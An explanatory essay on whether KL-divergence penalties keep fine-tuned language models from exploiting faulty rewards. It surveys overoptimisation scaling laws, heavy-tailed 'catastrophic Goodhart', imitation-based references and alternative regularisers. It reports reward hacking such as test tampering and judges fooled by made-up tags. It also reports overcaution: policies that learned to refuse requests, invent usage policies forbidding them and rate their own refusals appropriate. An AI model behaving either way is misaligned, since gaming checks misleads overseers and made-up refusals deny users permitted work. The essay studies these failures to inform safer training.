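A question on the forum LessWrong, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, asks whether limits on policy change explain why language models seldom pursue their goals in absurd ways, such as getting someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing up the building. The post suggests that game-playing systems of the 2010s often failed like this and that language models rarely do. One possible reason is that modern methods shift probability between actions the model already takes, so it is unlikely to try an explosion unless similar plans have worked for it before.

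Most of the methods that the post lists, from trust regions to PPO, limit how much the policy changes in a single update. Like clipping, these limits let a policy move any distance from its base over a long run. DPO, which the post also lists, is different because its log-ratio compares the policy with a fixed reference. The trend the post describes is real, but it is mostly towards stable training, and recent recipes for agents have moved away from a fixed base.

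The public OLMo run suggests that a fixed penalty isn't necessary for stable training when the reward is checkable. Over about a million responses, the reward increased while the divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert describes as a healthy pattern. Developers can still record the divergence without penalising it, and a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

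One reply to the post argues that the penalty keeps sentences from becoming gibberish but has little influence on long-term plans, so a model could still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the reference policy would tamper with a test once in a thousand attempts, and the trained policy learns to do so every time. This change adds log 1000, or 6.9 nats, to the divergence, and the fluent text that carries out the tampering may add very little. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, which could outweigh a modest gain in reward. At β = 0.001 it is 0.007, which is negligible next to a reward of 1 for passing the test.

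## What the penalty protects against and where it fails

The safety argument for the KL penalty, which is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward, has three premises:

1. The reference policy behaves acceptably.
2. The proxy reward, which the learner maximises, agrees well with the true reward on responses like the reference's.
3. A policy with a low KL divergence from the reference gives responses like the reference's.

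If all three hold, a learner that raises the proxy reward while keeping divergence low should also raise the true reward. The worst-case interpretation makes this exact for errors inside the adversary's allowed set, but real errors may lie outside it.

### Accuracy near the reference

Suppose the third response in the three-response example is really worthless, so the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, while the proxy rewards are still 0, 1 and 2.

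| β | π* | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | (0.700, 0.250, 0.050) | 0 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 2 | (0.561, 0.330, 0.109) | 0.052 | 0.548 | 0.330 |
| 1 | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | 0.252 | 0.811 | 0.389 |
| 0.5 | (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 1.106 | 1.385 | 0.350 |
| 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 2.993 | 2.000 | 0.000 |

The error does little damage while the third response is rare. As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about 0.40 and then falls to zero, a pattern called overoptimisation.

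Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and its choices between pairs of responses trained smaller proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward followed

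d(a − b log d) for PPO and d(a − bd) for best-of-n,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. They chose the second formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy reward at any given divergence went up, but the true reward stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of true reward against divergence, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference.

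Later work has extended these measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the useful amount of divergence depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and no policy can gain more than

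σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this limit. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, that happens at 13.3 nats, and doubling the data adds only 0.69 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew in line with √(log M), which explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. A plain log M fitted almost as well, so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

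A KL budget in nats doesn't transfer easily between training methods or model sizes. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used only samples from the reference policy to estimate the highest reward possible at each divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. The same divergence can therefore reflect very different amounts of optimisation. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs with only an entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences where the smaller and larger models did not immediately collapse.

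A large model used in place of the true reward also makes errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When policies were trained against judges that scored responses directly, the gpt-oss-120b score rose and then fell, as usual. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring were rated highly by gpt-oss-120b as well, so these runs would count as successes by the measure that Gao and colleagues introduced. But these policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. One of them won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that uses another model as the judge. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty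 by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

Some evidence favours the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a small language model judging the answers. True accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a penalty and rose to 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty. In these experiments, unpenalised models fooled the judge with surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags. When a program checked the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about equally well with and without the penalty, and a smaller model did worse with it (44.2 per cent compared with 52.1). This fits the common practice of keeping the penalty mainly for learned rewards.

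### What a small divergence allows

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a policy occasionally does something the reference almost never does. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1 per cent and scales down all the others equally. The divergence is

0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.082 nats.

One nat is enough to raise the same response to 9.5 per cent, and 10 nats to 76 per cent.

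The learner gains from such a change only if the rare response's score is high enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the proxy's error follows a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, so that it exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5). The error that occurs once in a million responses is about 10,000, and giving such a response 1 per cent of the time adds about 100 to the expected proxy reward. If the error instead exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the one-in-a-million error is only 13.8 and adds about 0.14. The penalty is 0.082β in both cases.

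Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a formal version of this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward whose KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

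In the proof, the total probability of all rewards above a threshold t is raised to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these rewards is at least t, so they add at least c to the expected reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(reward > t)), where P is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. The next table applies this construction to the Pareto error, with the rare event treated as a single response that adds 100 to the expected reward in every case.

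| Error | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00105 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000013 |

With the exponential tail, the logarithm equals t, so the divergence approaches c and rarer responses offer no saving.

If the true reward is light-tailed, it doesn't share in this gain, because its average has to return to the reference policy's level as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, since a light-tailed true reward ends up no worse than where it started. But if rare responses can do enormous harm, the loss can be enormous even when the divergence is small. Such a policy is also hard to detect. If it misbehaves 1 per cent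 of the time, someone who reads 100 responses has a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of the true reward. Write V for the true reward and X for the error. The factor that reweights the reference then splits in two:

exp( (V + X)/β ) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The optimal policy gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, and the error only adds to the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true reward then grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided the true reward has no upper bound. This argument holds only if Z is finite. Z is finite at every β when the tails are normal, but with the exponential error above, it is finite only when β is greater than 1.

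### Are current reward errors light-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The evidence from random strings of tokens was less clear, though still consistent with a light tail.

Random samples seldom include extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that scored unusually high. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. They point out that a policy could gain far more at the same divergence by favouring ordinary high-scoring responses.

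This is the best defence of the penalty against the heavy-tail theorem, but there are others. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, and many checkable rewards are either 0 or 1. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low divergence from the reference exist, and a learner that samples from its own policy may never find the rare responses those policies rely on.

The penalty may not work in future systems. For example, an agent rewarded by trading profits has a heavy-tailed reward, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. If a designer adjusts β to hold the divergence at a fixed target, the target limits how much true reward the policy can gain, but the policy may still be able to raise the proxy reward by making rare errors more severe.

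Overoptimisation also happens with light tails, as Gao and colleagues' curves show. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that errors depend on the true reward, since a response that exploits the proxy may have features that people dislike. They illustrate the danger with a true reward that is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and every tail is light. Yet nearly all the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses with large errors. (They say that the average true reward above a rising proxy threshold tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because mediocre responses at the top of the range need slightly smaller errors, but it still stops growing.)

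### When the reference is an imitation

The penalty preserves the reference policy's bad behaviour as well as its good behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measures this effect with graders that accept both honest solutions and hacks. In one setting, ordinary training had made hacks rarer than they were in the reference, but raising β to 0.3 undid the improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty therefore helps only if the reference's mix of honest solutions and hacks is better than the mix that training would reach without it.

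Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to a language model without staying close to people, because the model is only a prediction of what people would write. Suppose a human teacher never insults a student, but an imitator does so 1 per cent of the time because its training data doesn't rule insults out. The divergence from teacher to imitator is only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has no penalty, yet its divergence from the teacher is infinite because it sometimes does something the teacher never does.

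An imitator's predictions of a person are least accurate in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any such hypothesis can be extended with the instruction "after event E, maximise reward", where E has never happened before. If the addition takes Δ bits, the new hypothesis starts with about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until E occurs, so no amount of earlier data can change that ratio.

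Once E occurs, a learner can follow the added instruction for the rest of its life with a total divergence of at most Δ log 2 nats, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way. For a 20-bit instruction, the limit would be 13.9 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that could serve as E, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

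No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so an experiment tested the idea with Mixtral, an open model. Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in conversation, and PPO trained the teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. A constant penalty had been hard to tune because it either stopped the teacher from learning or became negligible once the teacher found a high-reward strategy.

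The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teachers 85 per cent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat teachers 89 per cent of the time.

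Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the 10-nat policy was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. In longer conversations, the same total budget allowed at least as large a share of empty replies, despite a lower divergence per token. Developers who report only the average divergence per token could miss this. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because it covers just six trained agents and one reward, and because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

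Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives A 0.8 and B 0. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help. As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so a KL limit towards the imitator is at least as strict as one towards the demonstrator.

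The probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time, but the agent may need human supervision for a long time. The agent also can't do anything the demonstrator might never do, which rules out some superhuman strategies along with the dangerous ones. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model.

### Other limits on the policy

Quantilization, which Taylor studied in 2016, limits the policy more directly. A quantilizer ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q at 1 per cent, no response can become more than 100 times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-million response stays at or below one in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy limited only to that KL divergence could give the same response 38 per cent of the time.

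A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the reference's, however wrong the proxy is. But the same limit applies to good responses. If the reference solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, the quantilizer solves it at most once in 1,000. It also needs about 100 drafts for each response, unless a developer trains a model to imitate its responses.

Chi-squared penalties, which Huang and colleagues proposed for preference training in 2024, penalise large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100, compared with 0.082 nats of KL. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in expected reward can't exceed the reward's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of this divergence. A small chi-squared divergence thus guarantees a small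 gain whenever the variance is finite, as it is for many heavy-tailed distributions.

The Pareto error with index 1.5 has infinite variance, so even this guarantee fails for it. In the three rows of the earlier table, the chi-squared divergence falls from 100 to 10 to 1 while the contribution stays at 100. The chi-squared penalty also obstructs useful learning. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a thousand to one in two gives a chi-squared divergence of 249, compared with a KL divergence of 2.8 nats.

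Some alternatives are less strict than KL, such as a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit, only actions that maximise the proxy reward become more likely. The learner can move 1 per cent of its probability to an action that a perfectly trustworthy reference would never take, whereas a finite KL divergence rules that out.

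Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the states that two policies visit instead of their actions. In a physical environment, a small change in action can have large effects. One unusual turn of the wheel, for example, may put a car on a different road for the rest of the journey. Comparing states would capture the full change in route, but it requires estimating how often each policy reaches each state. The method offers less benefit in text generation, because the finished text already records every action. Kwa and colleagues add that the heavy-tail problem remains if the comparison uses KL divergence.

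### Improving the reward signal

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy reward without repairing the proxy. One way to repair the proxy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why correcting reward errors matters most when the penalty is weak. Overestimating a response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its weight in π* by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. They prove that with an average of n models, the expected loss of true reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

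That proof assumes the models' errors average out to zero. If every model learned from the same labellers to overrate long answers, for instance, averaging would not remove that error. Training and running several reward models also takes more computation.

Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularisation, which leaves the proxy reward unchanged and steers the policy towards regions where the proxy is more likely to be accurate. It penalises the squared length of the policy gradient, which favours flat optima. They argue that exploits often lie on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, and they credit the same flat optima for the success of reference resets. The program estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters.

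In the experiment with the small judge, the gradient penalty reached 67.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.5 for the KL penalty. It also beat the KL penalty on general instructions, where the 3-billion-parameter model trained with it won 59.2 per cent of comparisons, compared with 44.2 with no regularisation. The extra gradient lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed. The method offers no protection when the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region. A judge that reliably rewarded every confident answer would create such a region, and the gradient penalty could lead the policy towards it.
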